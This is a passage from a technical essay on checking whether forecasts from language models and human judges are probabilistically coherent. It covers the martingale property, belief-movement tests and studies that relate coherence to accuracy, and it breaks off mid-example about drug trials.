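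They took this as support for treating the probabilities a model gives within one conversation as a genuine distribution, but noted that their tests don't show coherence in general. The laws they tested cover paraphrases, totals and implications, and none involves a conditional probability. In a later experiment based on the game Twenty Questions, models without reasoning soon gave probabilities that differed from those Bayes' rule implied from their own stated likelihoods.

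Filbry and colleagues suggest that AI systems for scientific work should keep an explicit record of their beliefs and carry it between conversations. Bengio and colleagues rule this out for the Predictor itself. They require it to be stateless, meaning that each answer depends only on the current question. This is partly because a system without memory would be less able to carry out a plan over many answers. The Predictor's coherence across questions would therefore have to come from its training.

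## Checks on forecasts for different dates and on changes of forecast

Questions about the distant future usually have a deadline, and a forecaster revises its answers as the deadline approaches. While a question is still open, a tester can compare forecasts made today for several deadlines, or track how one forecast changes as news arrives.

### Different deadlines

An event that happens by the end of 2030 has also happened by the end of 2035, so the probability for 2030 cannot be higher than the probability for 2035. This is the implication check applied to dates, and a forecaster that gives 30% for every deadline passes it.

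Asking about the years in between makes the check stricter. Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% chance of a peace treaty by the end of 2030 and a 35% chance of one by the end of 2035. It must then give a 15% chance that the first treaty comes in 2031–2035. It must also give an 18.75% chance (0.15/0.80) of a treaty by the end of 2035 if there is none by the end of 2030. A forecaster that still answers 35% to this conditional question has ignored the years that would have passed without a treaty.

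In 2023, Fluri and colleagues ran a test of this kind with quantities instead of probabilities. They wrote 50 questions and asked each one for 2025, 2028, 2032, 2036 and 2040. Some questions were about sports records, which can only improve, and others were about running totals, such as how many people will have climbed Mount Everest. They measured the order of the five answers with Spearman's rank correlation, ρ, which is 1 for the right order and −1 for the reverse, and defined the violation as (1 − ρ)/2. The violation was above 0.2 on 42.0% of the questions for GPT-3.5-turbo and 16.0% for GPT-4.

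Swapping two neighbouring answers gives a score of 0.05, while moving the first answer to fourth place gives 0.30. A score above 0.2 therefore means the answers were badly out of order. The measure ignores the size of an error, so a record that gets slower by a hundredth of a second counts as much as one that gets slower by a second. It can also penalise a forecast that could come true. A forecast that a record will stand until 2036 and fall by 2040 scores 0.15 under the usual treatment of ties. No other pattern of ties in correctly ordered answers scores higher (ρ is undefined if all five are equal), so ties alone cannot explain the scores above 0.2.

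### Why the average forecast should stay the same

The treaty forecasts also fix what the forecaster should say later. Suppose that by the end of 2030 it has learned nothing relevant except whether there is a treaty. There is a 20% chance that its forecast for 2035 will have risen to 100%, and an 80% chance that it will have fallen to 18.75%. The average is

0.20 × 1 + 0.80 × 0.1875 = 0.35

which is today's forecast. The same holds for any evidence. Let *e* stand for the different things the forecaster might learn, exactly one of which it will learn. If its new probability for A is P(A given *e*), the law of total probability gives the average new probability:

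Σ P(*e*) × P(A given *e*) = P(A)

Under the martingale property, a forecaster's present probability equals the average of the probabilities it expects to hold later. The forecaster may be sure that its forecast will change, but it cannot expect a rise or a fall on average, because it should already have adjusted its forecast for any such change.

The average has to include questions that resolve in the meantime, with a final value of 100% or 0%. A tester who looked in 2031 only at unsigned treaties would see every forecast fall from 35% to 18.75% and might suspect a bias. The fall is correct, and the sample leaves out the signed treaties, whose forecasts rose to 100%.

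A forecaster that violates the property can lose money to someone who bets at two different times. Suppose it gives A 50% today and is certain to give A 60% tomorrow, whatever it learns. A bettor can buy a ticket that pays $1 if A happens for 50 cents today, sell it back for 60 cents tomorrow and keep 10 cents. Philosophers call this a diachronic Dutch book; in an ordinary Dutch book, all the bets are placed at the same time. The main objection is that the forecaster never holds both prices at once. Two neighbours who price the same ticket at 50 and 60 cents can be exploited in the same way, although neither is incoherent, and it is not obvious why someone must agree with her future self more than with her neighbour. The Dutch book argument is stronger against a forecaster that already plans to raise its price, because it can foresee the loss today.

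### Movement and uncertainty

The martingale property is hard to test on one question, because it concerns an average over all possible courses of events, and only one occurs. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2021) derived a consequence of the property that a tester can check by averaging over many questions. The movement of a forecast is the sum of its squared changes. The uncertainty of a forecast with probability *p* is *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a forecaster that updates correctly, the expected movement equals the expected reduction in uncertainty.

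The proof takes one line of algebra. If the forecast changes from *p* to *p*′, the movement minus the reduction in uncertainty is

(*p*′ − *p*)² − [*p*(1 − *p*) − *p*′(1 − *p*′)] = (2*p* − 1)(*p* − *p*′)

Under the martingale property, the average of *p*′ equals *p*, so the right side averages zero at every step and therefore over the whole path. If the question eventually resolves, no uncertainty remains at the end, so the expected total movement equals the initial uncertainty.

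Take a forecast that goes from 0.5 to 0.8, then to 0.4, then to 0.7.

| Step | Movement | Reduction in uncertainty | Excess movement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 0.09 | 0.25 − 0.16 = 0.09 | 0 |
| 0.8 to 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.16 − 0.24 = −0.08 | 0.24 |
| 0.4 to 0.7 | 0.09 | 0.24 − 0.21 = 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Whole path | 0.34 | 0.04 | 0.30 |

The forecast changed three times, from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.4 to 0.7, and ended almost as uncertain as it began. A rational forecaster could have produced this path, even though it looks like overreaction. Suppose the first piece of news was equally likely to move the forecast to 0.8 or 0.2. From 0.8, the next piece had a two-thirds chance of moving it to 1 and a one-third chance of moving it to 0.4. From 0.4, the last piece was equally likely to move it to 0.7 or 0.1. Every step satisfies the martingale property, and this path occurs one time in twelve. The excess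 still averages zero, because the forecast is four times as likely to go from 0.5 to 0.8 and then to 1, a path with less movement (0.13) than reduction in uncertainty (0.25).

A single path is strong evidence against a forecaster only if the forecast moves an extreme amount. Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 draft shows that a rational forecaster who starts at 50% has less than a 5% chance of a total movement (the sum of the squared changes) above 2.69, however the evidence arrives. Exceeding that would take eight swings between 20% and 80%. They suspect that the true limit is nearer 1.31. No single path can show that a forecast moved too little. For example, a politician might be certain to win unless he makes a gaffe, with a tiny risk of one each day and an even chance of winning overall. Half the time, a rational forecast would rise from 50% to 100% in steps so small that their squares add up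 to almost nothing.

Many paths together can provide much more evidence than one, because the excess should average zero on every kind of question. Suppose 100 unrelated questions have an average excess of 0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.20. The standard error of the average is 0.02, so the average is 2.5 standard errors from zero. A gap that large would occur by chance only about 1% of the time. The questions don't need to have resolved, but they must be independent, because fifty forecasts that react to the same poll provide little more evidence than one. Augenblick and Rabin recommend this calculation only when the total movement in the sample is at least 3, because many tiny steps like those of the gaffe-prone politician can otherwise produce a false alarm.

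Noise in the answers adds movement without adding information. If each stated forecast differs from the underlying one by an independent random error with variance σ², the average excess rises by 2σ² per update. If a language model's answers vary between runs with a standard deviation of five percentage points, noise adds 0.005 to the average excess per update, or 0.30 over 60 daily updates, which is as much as the excess in the table. Averaging several runs on each date would reduce the noise.

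The formula for the excess also shows which errors the test can detect. The excess is positive when forecasts above 50% tend to fall and those below 50% tend to rise. Overreacting to news and neglecting prior odds both have this effect, while underreaction and strong confirmation bias have the opposite effect. A step that starts at exactly 50% always has an excess of zero, so a forecaster whose forecasts always went from 50% to 75% would pass.

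Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. On average, their forecasts moved 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Ordinary reporting error is an unlikely explanation, since it would have to scatter the answers over about half of the probability scale. The predictions of an algorithm that updated during baseball games moved slightly too little. On the betting exchange Betfair, movement nearly equaled the fall in uncertainty after the researchers removed very rapid price changes.

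Economists have related tests for quantities such as inflation, which institutions forecast for the same date at several horizons. In 2012, Andrew Patton and Allan Timmermann proposed a set of these multi-horizon tests, some of which need no data on the variable that the forecasts concern. The reason is that a later forecast equals the earlier one plus a revision. Under the martingale property the revision is uncorrelated with the earlier forecast, so the variances add:

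Variance of later forecasts = variance of earlier forecasts + variance of revisions

Across many dates, forecasts made shortly before the date must therefore vary at least as much as those made long before. Suppose an institution's inflation forecasts two years ahead range from 0% to 6%, while its forecasts one month ahead for the same dates are all near 2%. Much of the variation in the early forecasts cannot have reflected information about inflation, and one can conclude this without knowing what inflation turned out to be.

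### Simulated evidence and real evidence

The average in the martingale property weights each possible piece of evidence by its probability. The derivation uses the forecaster's own probabilities, so coherence is enough to guarantee the result. If the evidence comes from the real world, the weights are its actual frequencies, and the property holds only if the forecaster also has the right expectations about the evidence. Augenblick and Rabin assume this when they require the forecaster's starting probability to match the true one.

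A forecaster is 90% sure that a fair coin is biased to land heads 80% of the time, and gives the remaining 10% to the coin being fair. Its probability of heads on the next flip is therefore 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.77. Under Bayes' rule, the forecaster's probability that the coin is biased rises to 0.72/0.77 if the coin lands heads and falls to 0.18/0.23 if it lands tails.

| Toss | New belief in the bias | Probability according to the forecaster | True probability |
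|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.935 | 0.77 | 0.50 |
| Tails | 0.783 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| Average new belief | | 0.900 | 0.859 |

If the forecaster simulates the tosses itself, heads comes up 77% of the time and its average updated belief stays at 90%. Over real tosses, the average falls to about 86% and keeps falling. After ten real tosses with five heads, the belief is 49%. The forecaster is coherent and applies Bayes' rule correctly throughout, but real evidence moves its belief in a predictable direction because its starting belief was wrong.

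The movement test can detect this. Over real tosses, the average excess on the first toss is 0.033, with a standard deviation of 0.061. A single toss is too noisy to reveal the excess, but with 50 such coins the average would typically be almost four standard errors above zero. We can run the test without knowing whether any of the coins is biased, but the tosses must be real, so it still relies on outcomes, though not those of the original question.

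Some other mistaken forecasters would pass this test. If the forecaster starts 50% sure of the bias, its average belief after one real toss falls to 45%, but its excess movement is zero, as it always is for a step that starts at 50%. A forecaster that is completely certain of the bias, or that ignores the tosses, never changes its belief, so its movement and its reduction in uncertainty are both zero however many tails it sees. Augenblick and Rabin regard this leniency as partly an advantage, since a rational person can miss a piece of news. But passing is weak evidence of calibration for a forecaster that hardly ever changes its belief.

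### Language models that generate their own evidence

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, tested the martingale property on data that the models generated themselves. In their example, a company running a drug trial has results for 50 of 100 patients and asks a language model to fill in the rest. If the model is coherent, its prediction for the next patient should not change, on average, after it generates results for some of the others, because those results contain no new information.

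Their simplest experiment used a biased coin. They gave each model 50 results, had it continue the sequence many times, and compared the continuations with those of a Bayesian model. When the continuations were 25 results long, most models stayed within the range expected from chance, with GPT-4 the main exception. Models fell outside that range more often when the continuations were 100 long. On sequences of numbers drawn from a bell curve, every model tested except GPT-3.5 clearly failed.

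Long continuations are a harsh test. Falck and colleagues point out that a 1% chance of going astray at each step becomes a 63% chance of going astray at least once in 100 steps. All of these models are now several generations old, so the experiment is more interesting for its method than for its results.

*From Drift to Coherence* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the test to ordinary multiple-choice questions instead of coins. Two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, answered the same question repeatedly in one sequence, with the earlier answers in view. Because there were few possible answers, the researchers could calculate the model's exact probabilities for the next one. On a commonsense question, Llama's average probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled.

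Beginning the sequence with a few "seed" answers that the model had given independently reduced the drift, as did fine-tuning the model to make its early probabilities match its later ones. The table shows the effect on Llama's expected calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and the share of its answers that were right (lower is better).

| Method | TinyMMLU | AI2-ARC | CommonsenseQA |
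|---|---|---|---|
| Asked directly | 0.246 | 0.125 | 0.107 |
| Repeated answers, five seeds | 0.128 | 0.126 | 0.197 |
| Fine-tuned, five seeds | 0.157 | 0.085 | 0.067 |

Using seeds halved the calibration error on one set of questions and nearly doubled it on another. Fine-tuning with five seeds gave better calibration than direct questioning on all three sets, but fine-tuning with a single seed made calibration worse on AI2-ARC, with an error of 0.194. Kim and colleagues conclude that removing the drift makes a model self-consistent but doesn't ensure that it is well calibrated.

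A model can fully satisfy the property while treating its own guesses as proof. Suppose it gives answer A a 60% chance and then always repeats its first answer. After one answer, its probability for A is 100% in 60% of cases and 0% in the other 40%. The average is still 60%, and the movement equals the reduction in uncertainty, although the model has gained no information about the question.

### Changes of mind during reasoning

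A model's written reasoning may also change its forecast. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, tested whether one can predict the direction of such changes from the model's initial belief. They used forecasting questions, contested opinions from the Reddit forum r/ChangeMyView, and decisions on whether a conference should accept a paper. GPT-4o read the reasoning of each model and estimated the probability it expressed at each stage. The researchers then fitted a line to the results:

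change in belief = *M* × initial belief + constant + error

The slope *M* is the Martingale Score, and it should be zero. A positive score means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already leaned, which He and colleagues call entrenchment. They tested six models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, each with three system prompts. When a single model reasoned step by step, the score was positive in 51 of 54 combinations of model, prompt and subject. The average score was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for paper decisions and 0.103 for contested opinions.

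A score of 0.037 is small, meaning that at each step of reasoning a forecast of 80% moves about two percentage points further upwards than a forecast of 20%, though this difference may add up over many steps. When two copies of a model debated a forecasting question instead, none of the 18 scores differed significantly from zero. Random errors in GPT-4o's readings are unlikely to explain the positive scores, because when it reads an initial belief as too high, the following change looks too low, which lowers the slope.

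Besides entrenchment, a high score could come from reasoning that corrects overly cautious first forecasts. Suppose a model first gives 60% to events that happen 75% of the time and 40% to events that happen 25% of the time. If its reasoning then moves these forecasts to 75% and 25%, the score is 1.5, far higher than any He and colleagues found, even though the forecasts improved. A predictable change shows that the first and last forecasts are inconsistent, but either could be at fault. In the forecasting experiments, settings with scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores, which is evidence against excess caution as the explanation there. He and colleagues could not demonstrate the same link for paper decisions.

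The score also misses a uniform drift. If reasoning adds five percentage points to every forecast, the constant in the equation absorbs the change and the slope is zero, even though the martingale property fails. He and colleagues tested only how models respond to their own reasoning, and left the response to new external evidence for later work.

### Evidence from outside

Filbry and colleagues gave models external evidence in ProteinWorld, a simulated laboratory. For each test, they invented classes of protein, the properties of each class and the experiments that measure those properties, so that a model could not rely on memory. The model received starting probabilities for the classes, chose experiments and revised its probabilities after each result. The researchers had written the rules for each test, so they could compare the revised probabilities with those given by Bayes' rule.

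As in the Twenty Questions game, models without step-by-step reasoning generally departed from Bayes' rule. Modern reasoning models calculated the exact probabilities in the simpler worlds and remained consistent over more than ten results. When they could run code, they also came close in worlds where no exact formula exists. They did much better than the models of 2024, which suggests that calculation is no longer the main obstacle.

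However, ProteinWorld gives every model the correct starting probabilities and all the information needed to work out how likely each result is. The forecaster with the fair coin would also do perfectly there, since its only mistake was its starting belief. For a forecast about a treaty in 2035, the forecaster has to supply its own starting probabilities.

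## Whether more coherent forecasters are more accurate

Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest coherent one lowers its total squared error, but the more coherent of two forecasters may still know less. Researchers test whether coherence and accuracy go together by scoring the same forecasters on both, using questions with known answers. If the two are closely related, coherence could help people choose a forecaster for questions that never resolve.

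One can also check whether a single forecaster makes larger errors where its answers conflict. This can give a different result from comparing forecasters with each other. A forecaster's conflicting answers may be its least accurate ones even though a rival with more conflicts is more accurate overall.

### Correlations for ten checks

Paleka and colleagues compared forecasters built on eight models from 2024, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview, with and without step-by-step reasoning. The table shows the correlation between the forecasters' average violations and their Brier scores. A correlation near 1 means that the more coherent forecasters were more accurate, and one near 0 means that coherence was a poor predictor of accuracy. A negative correlation means that the more coherent forecasters tended to be less accurate.

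| Check | Arbitrage, forecasting sites | Arbitrage, news articles | Frequentist, forecasting sites | Frequentist, news articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | 0.60 | −0.36 | 0.67 | −0.13 |
| Paraphrase | 0.57 | 0.13 | 0.61 | 0.24 |
| Implication | 0.51 | 0.21 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| And | 0.68 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Or | 0.14 | −0.24 | 0.24 | −0.31 |
| Sum rule | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| But | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.67 | 0.77 |
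| Product rule | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.87 | 0.69 |
| Chain of two conditions | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Total probability | 0.20 | −0.11 | 0.77 | 0.06 |
| All checks combined | 0.62 | 0.49 | 0.85 | 0.66 |

The product rule's correlation of 0.92 is the highest of 40 for single checks, so luck probably inflates it a little. But the product rule and the chain both stay at 0.69 or above in every column, which is hard to explain by luck alone. The sum rule and "or" were nearly useless as guides to accuracy.

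Paleka and colleagues conclude that checks on conditional probabilities are the best proxies for accuracy. Total probability doesn't fit this well, since it also uses conditional forecasts and its correlations range from −0.11 to 0.77. Another possible explanation is that some checks are too easy for an uninformed forecaster. Only three of the ten checks catch a forecaster that answers 50% to everything: "but", the product rule and the chain. On the news questions, these three have the highest arbitrage correlations. On the other checks, a model that retreats towards 50% whenever it knows little can look very coherent while its Brier score suffers. (The pattern is weaker on questions from forecasting sites, where "but" has an arbitrage correlation of only 0.20.)

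All these numbers come from a small sample. With a dozen independent forecasters, a measured correlation of 0.60 would be compatible with true values from about 0.04 to 0.87, and one of −0.36 would be compatible with values from about −0.77 to 0.27. So the negative correlations may be due to chance. The forecasters also weren't independent, because some ran on the same model with different prompts.

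The researchers left out forecasters with Brier scores worse than 0.25, such as the basic version of Llama 3.1 8B. Forecasters that bad are likely to be incoherent too, and a few of them could produce a high correlation even if coherence and accuracy were unrelated among the rest. Leaving them out makes the result more convincing, but it also limits the result to forecasters with some skill.

According to Paleka and colleagues, a 2023 study by Harsh Raj and colleagues found little or no correlation between a model's consistency across paraphrases and its accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions meant to elicit common falsehoods. This is unsurprising on these questions, since a model that has learned a falsehood can repeat it however the question is worded.

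### Fifteen models and the stock market

Andrews and Sarkar ranked 15 models by coherence and by accuracy on their 14 questions about a stock's next-day return, and found a correlation of 0.91 between the two rankings. The models differed far more in coherence than in accuracy. Their arbitrage scores varied by a factor of about 100, while their Brier scores all fell between 0.197 and 0.216. Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in coherence, but only 32 did in Brier score.

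The Brier scores are close together because next-day returns are almost unpredictable. If 15% of returns fall in each of the two outer ranges and 35% in each of the two inner ones, a forecaster that knows only these frequencies and states them has an expected Brier score of 0.203 over the 14 questions, about the same as the models' scores. A model can hardly do better than this, but it can do worse by giving probabilities that differ from the frequencies, for example because its answers are incoherent.

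Part of the correlation therefore arises because any violation implies a minimum error. Mistral Small 3.2 had an average arbitrage score of 0.199, so moving its forecasts to the nearest coherent ones would have lowered its Brier score by at least 0.199²/14, or about 0.003, whatever the stocks did. That is about a seventh of the gap between the best and worst models. On political questions, where forecasters differ much more in what they know, the same violations would explain less of the difference in accuracy.

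Andrews and Sarkar also warn that several of the models may have seen the outcomes, because their training data ran past the dates in the sample. A model that remembered an outcome could give 100% to every event that included it and 0% to the others. Those forecasts would be both coherent and accurate, so memory alone could produce a correlation between coherence and accuracy. No model can have remembered many outcomes, because its Brier score would then have been far below 0.20. But remembering even one stock-day in 20 would improve a model's Brier score by about 0.010, half the gap between the best and worst models, which could change the ranking.

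### Measuring whether forecasts tell one story

FutureSearch argues that simple logical checks catch only very bad forecasters. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which presents the forecasting benchmark Prophet Arena, partly supports this. Its simple checks covered mutually exclusive outcomes and nested ones, such as Bitcoin ending 2026 above $200,000 and above $220,000. Most models scored so well on them that the results could do little to separate good forecasters from mediocre ones.

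FutureSearch measures something broader than coherence. Suppose an agent gives an 8% chance that Russia invades a European country other than Ukraine, and a 7% chance that it invades Austria. These forecasts are coherent, but they imply an absurd 87.5% chance that Austria will be among the targets if Russia invades any such country.

A reviewing model reads an agent's forecasts in date order, looks for combinations like this and revises the numbers so that they are plausible together. In the Austrian example, a sensible revision would raise the 8% a little and lower the 7% a lot. The agent's score is the total size of these revisions in percentage points, divided by the number of questions.

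FutureSearch applied this measure to nine agents on 1,430 resolved questions. The agents could search only a frozen copy of the web from before the outcomes. The most accurate agent, built on Claude Opus 5, needed the least revision, at 0.96 points per question, and the least accurate, built on Claude Sonnet 5, needed the most, at 2.04 points. Across all nine agents, the rank correlation between consistency and accuracy was 0.85.

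Much of that correlation comes from these two agents. A rank correlation of 0.85 over nine agents means that the squared differences between their places in the two rankings add up to 18. The top and bottom agents have the same place in both rankings, so they contribute nothing to this sum. Without them, the correlation for the other seven is

1 − 6 × 18 / (7 × 48) = 0.68

If the two rankings were unrelated, a correlation at least this far from zero would occur about 11% of the time. Several agents also share a model. Four of the seven have Brier scores within 0.004 of each other, so their order in accuracy is uncertain. FutureSearch cautions that the training data of the winner, Opus 5, ended closer to the questions' dates than any other agent's, though FutureSearch's tests found no leaked answers.

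A bigger problem is that the reviewer uses its own knowledge. Probabilities of 8% and 7% don't violate the laws of probability, and the reviewer has to know something about Russia and Austria to see what is wrong with them. The measure therefore reflects both coherence and how plausible the reviewer finds the probabilities.

A reviewer that is a good forecaster could produce the same correlation without looking for inconsistencies. Suppose it moved every forecast a tenth of the way towards its own. The agents whose forecasts were furthest from the reviewer's would get the largest revisions, and they would tend to be the least accurate. One could test for this by having the reviewer forecast each question separately and checking whether an agent's distance from those forecasts predicts its accuracy just as well.

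The consistency score separated 26 of the 36 pairs of agents, compared with 22 for the Brier score. It is precise partly because luck in how events turn out doesn't affect it, but a precise measure of agreement with the reviewer would also separate the agents. FutureSearch sells forecasting and designed the measure itself, so it would be good to see someone else repeat the study with a different reviewer.

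### Which of one forecaster's answers to distrust

Potash's questions had exact answers, so he could compare coherence with accuracy question by question. He measured incoherence by the residual, which is the gap between a model's direct answer and the weighted average of its own conditional answers. Across 130 residuals per model, larger residuals went with larger errors in the direct answers for all seven models, with rank correlations from 0.40 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.62 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Grok 4.7's average error was 0.24 in log-odds when the residual was at most 0.1, and 1.15 when it was above 0.5.

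Part of this relation is arithmetical, as Potash points out. Let *e* be the error of the direct answer and *d* the error of the weighted average, both in log-odds and with their signs. The true value cancels when one subtracts one from the other, so

*r* = *e* − *d*, and therefore |*r*| ≤ |*e*| + |*d*|

A residual of 1 requires at least one of the two errors to be 0.5 or more. The arithmetic alone can also produce a substantial correlation. If *e* and *d* were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, the ordinary correlation between |*r*| and |*e*| would be 0.46, and the rank correlation similar. Potash's correlations are fairly close to this. Real errors don't fit this model exactly, because a hard question can increase both of them, and a misunderstanding that affects both equally cancels out of the residual.

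The residual is still useful as a warning because it can be calculated without knowing the right answer. But it doesn't show whether the direct answer or the weighted average is more accurate. When residuals were above 0.5, the weighted average was closer to the truth in 64% of cases for Gemini 3.8 Flash, but in only 28% for Haiku. A small residual isn't strong evidence of accuracy either. Even when residuals were at most 0.1, the models' average errors were between 0.21 and 0.41, or roughly 5 to 10 percentage points for probabilities near 50%.

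Chen and Li (2026), in *Probability Contracts*, measured how much error can be missed by checking only whether a system's answers agree. They invented 1,000 small populations for which one can calculate the exact probability of an event, and asked four systems about each event in two formats. For one event, the exact probability was 69.4%. Jev, an online service that returns probabilities, gave 84% when they asked about the event directly and 97% when they asked it to choose between two options. Two answers 13 points apart must have an average error of at least 6.5 points, whatever the true probability is. The actual average was 21.1 points, because both answers were too high.

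In general, if *p* and *p*′ are two answers to a question whose true probability is *q*,

average error = |*p* − *p*′|/2 + distance from *q* to the range between *p* and *p*′

Only the first term, the disagreement, can be measured without knowing the right answer. On average, it accounted for 11% to 52% of the error, depending on the system. Someone who measured only the disagreement would therefore have missed most of the error for three of the four systems and nearly half of it for the fourth.

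### Human judges

Psychologists have compared coherence with accuracy in people for decades, and for a long time they found little connection. Several groups' results pointed to a weak link at best, including those of Wright, Rowe and colleagues (1994) in *Coherence, Calibration, and Expertise in Judgmental Probability Forecasting*. Berg, Biele and Gigerenzer (2016) surveyed economists about the PSA test for prostate cancer and reached the conclusion in their title, *Consistent Bayesians Are No More Accurate Than Non-Bayesians*.

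*Clarifying the relationship between coherence and accuracy in probability judgments* (Zhu, Newall and colleagues, 2022) found a positive relation between the two. The paper suggests that the sampling account of human judgment could explain both this result and the earlier, weak ones. In that account, people who draw more mental samples become both more coherent and more accurate.

In a simple version of this account, an event has a 30% chance, and a person estimates its probability from *n* samples and the probability of its negation from another *n*. The expected squared error of each estimate is 0.21/*n*, and the expected squared gap between their total and 100% is 0.42/*n*. Someone who draws 20 samples for each estimate is therefore more accurate and more coherent, on average, than someone who draws five, and their Brier score is better by about 0.03. But if both people answer the same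 ten questions of this kind, luck in the outcomes typically shifts the difference between their scores by about 0.07, so a study with so few questions could easily find no relation between coherence and accuracy.

If coherent judges tend to be more accurate, it makes sense to give them more weight when combining forecasts. Suppose one judge gives 80% to an event and 20% to its negation, while another gives 40% and 90%. A plain average for the event is 60%. Giving the coherent judge three times the weight raises it to 70%. Christopher Karvetski and colleagues developed such a scheme in their 2013 paper *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts*. *Improving Accuracy by Coherence Weighting of Direct and Ratio Probability Judgments* reports that both this kind of weighting and adjusting judges' answers to make them coherent were beneficial in earlier studies. However,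 a judge who knows nothing and answers 50% to both questions would get full weight.

In *How Bad Is Incoherence?* (2016), Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig doubt that incoherence matters much in people's lives. They searched for evidence that people lose money through circular preferences (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) and found 107 articles, none of which showed anyone being exploited repeatedly. They also looked at preference reversals, where someone chooses one lottery ticket over another but puts a higher price on the one they rejected. Only four of 1,036 articles tested whether these reversals cost people anything. In one of the four experiments, participants reversed their preferences in a third of choices at first, but in fewer than 5% after nine rounds of losing money to a trader.

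This is good evidence that people learn to avoid exploitation, but it is less relevant to forecasts. A language model that answers questions in separate chats doesn't learn this way, since nobody bets against it. Berg and colleagues likewise found no sign that inconsistent beliefs about the PSA test led to economic loss, but men's beliefs about its benefits and drawbacks didn't explain their decisions about it either. If beliefs have little effect on decisions, inconsistent beliefs can't cause much loss through those decisions.

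Arkes and colleagues point out that incoherent forecasts can be more accurate than coherent ones. Suppose one person gives a 99% chance that HIV does not cause AIDS and a 1% chance that it does, while another gives 99.9% that it does and 1% that it doesn't. The second person's answers are incoherent because they add up to more than 100%, but they are far closer to the truth. The summed squared error is 1.96 for the coherent answers and 0.0001 for the incoherent ones.

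### Whether general ability explains the link

A more capable model may read questions better, keep its answers more consistent, and know more about the world. Coherence and accuracy would then rise together even if neither affected the other. Paleka and colleagues accept that this explains part of the correlation they found. For comparison, they correlated their forecasters' Brier scores with the models' error rates on the college-level part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The correlation was 0.55 for questions from forecasting sites and 0.38 for news questions.

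These figures allow a rough test. If general ability *G* is the only thing connecting coherence *C* with accuracy *B*, and the relations are linear, then

correlation(*C*, *B*) = correlation(*C*, *G*) × correlation(*G*, *B*)

No correlation exceeds 1, so the correlation between coherence and accuracy could not be higher than the correlation between ability and accuracy. If MMLU measured ability perfectly, this limit would be 0.55 for forecasting sites and 0.38 for news questions. The correlations for all checks combined are above these limits, at 0.62 and 0.85 for forecasting sites and 0.49 and 0.66 for news questions.

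So, sampling error aside, whatever MMLU measures can't explain the whole relation. But MMLU is a poor measure of the abilities that forecasting requires. If it correlated with those abilities at only 0.65, the limit for forecasting sites would rise to 0.55/0.65, or about 0.85, and general ability could explain the whole relation.

Another approach is to compare models of similar ability, as *Model Consistency as a Cheap yet Predictive Proxy for LLM Elo Scores* (2025) did. It measured how reliably a model picks the same winner when it judges contests between other models, which is a different kind of consistency. Across all models, this consistency had a correlation of 0.91 with their Elo scores, which are ratings based on people's preferences between models' answers. Within groups of similar models, the correlation fell to 0.74 for the weakest, 0.76 for the middle group and 0.12 for the strongest.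 The last figure suggests that this measure is little use for ranking the best models, though some fall is inevitable when the models in a group differ less.

With probability forecasts, too, the more accurate system can be the less coherent one. Chen and Li found this in two comparisons of Jev with Kev, an open model. Kev was more accurate at dividing 100% among several categories, but the probabilities it gave an event and the event's complement added up to about 151% on average, while Jev's typically missed 100% by nine points. When Chen and Li put the same yes-or-no question in two formats, Jev was more accurate, with an average error of 19 points against Kev's 29, but its answers differed by 19 points between formats and Kev's by only six.

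In Potash's test, the seven models' averages imply a rank correlation of about 0.8 between coherence and accuracy. But Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM 5.3 had the same average coherence residual, and Gemini's average error was nearly twice as large (0.73 against 0.41 in log-odds).

General ability doesn't explain everything in the stock-market test either. GPT-OSS-120B, released in August 2025, was the most coherent model there, ahead of much newer and stronger ones. The published rank correlation is so high that it must also have been among the seven most accurate of the 15 models. It may have stayed close to how often past returns fell in each range. Forecasts made that way fit together, and when returns are nearly unpredictable, they are also about as accurate as any forecast can be.

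Coherence can still help in choosing a forecaster if the same cause produces both coherence and accuracy, as long as that cause also improves accuracy on the questions that matter. For example, sticking to past frequencies works well for tomorrow's stock returns, but it may work badly for a question about technology in 2050, because there are few comparable past cases. If coherence and accuracy only share a cause, making a forecaster more coherent might not make it much more accurate. Paleka and colleagues tried this and saw no reliable gain in accuracy.

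## Errors that pass every coherence test

Coherence checks compare a forecaster's answers with one another, so they miss any mistake that runs consistently through all of them. A forecaster whose answers all come from a single probability distribution passes every such check, however wrong that distribution is.

A forecaster can pass every fair coherence check even if its probabilities are false. Let Q be any probability distribution over the possible joint outcomes of a set of questions. Suppose a forecaster answers each question with the total probability that Q gives to the outcomes in which the event happens, and each conditional question with the ratio of two such totals. A fair check must pass a forecaster that states the true probabilities, whatever they are, so this forecaster must pass if Q is true. The tester has only the forecaster's answers, which are the same if Q is false, so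 the forecaster must pass in that case too.

The proof also covers changes of forecast if the forecaster simulates the new evidence itself, because it draws that evidence from Q. Real evidence doesn't come from Q, so real tosses could show that the forecaster was wrong about the fair coin.

The argument applies unless the tester rules out some distributions in advance. FutureSearch's reviewer does this when it uses its knowledge of Europe to reject an 87.5% chance that Austria would be among the targets of a Russian invasion. The laws of probability alone don't rule out even Andrews and Sarkar's example of a forecaster that is certain every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

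### One wrong weight

Plausible errors can pass the checks too. Suppose two companies are each testing a drug, and let A be the success of the first trial and B the success of the second. A forecaster triples the weight of both combinations of results in which A happens, then rescales all four combinations so that they add up to 1.

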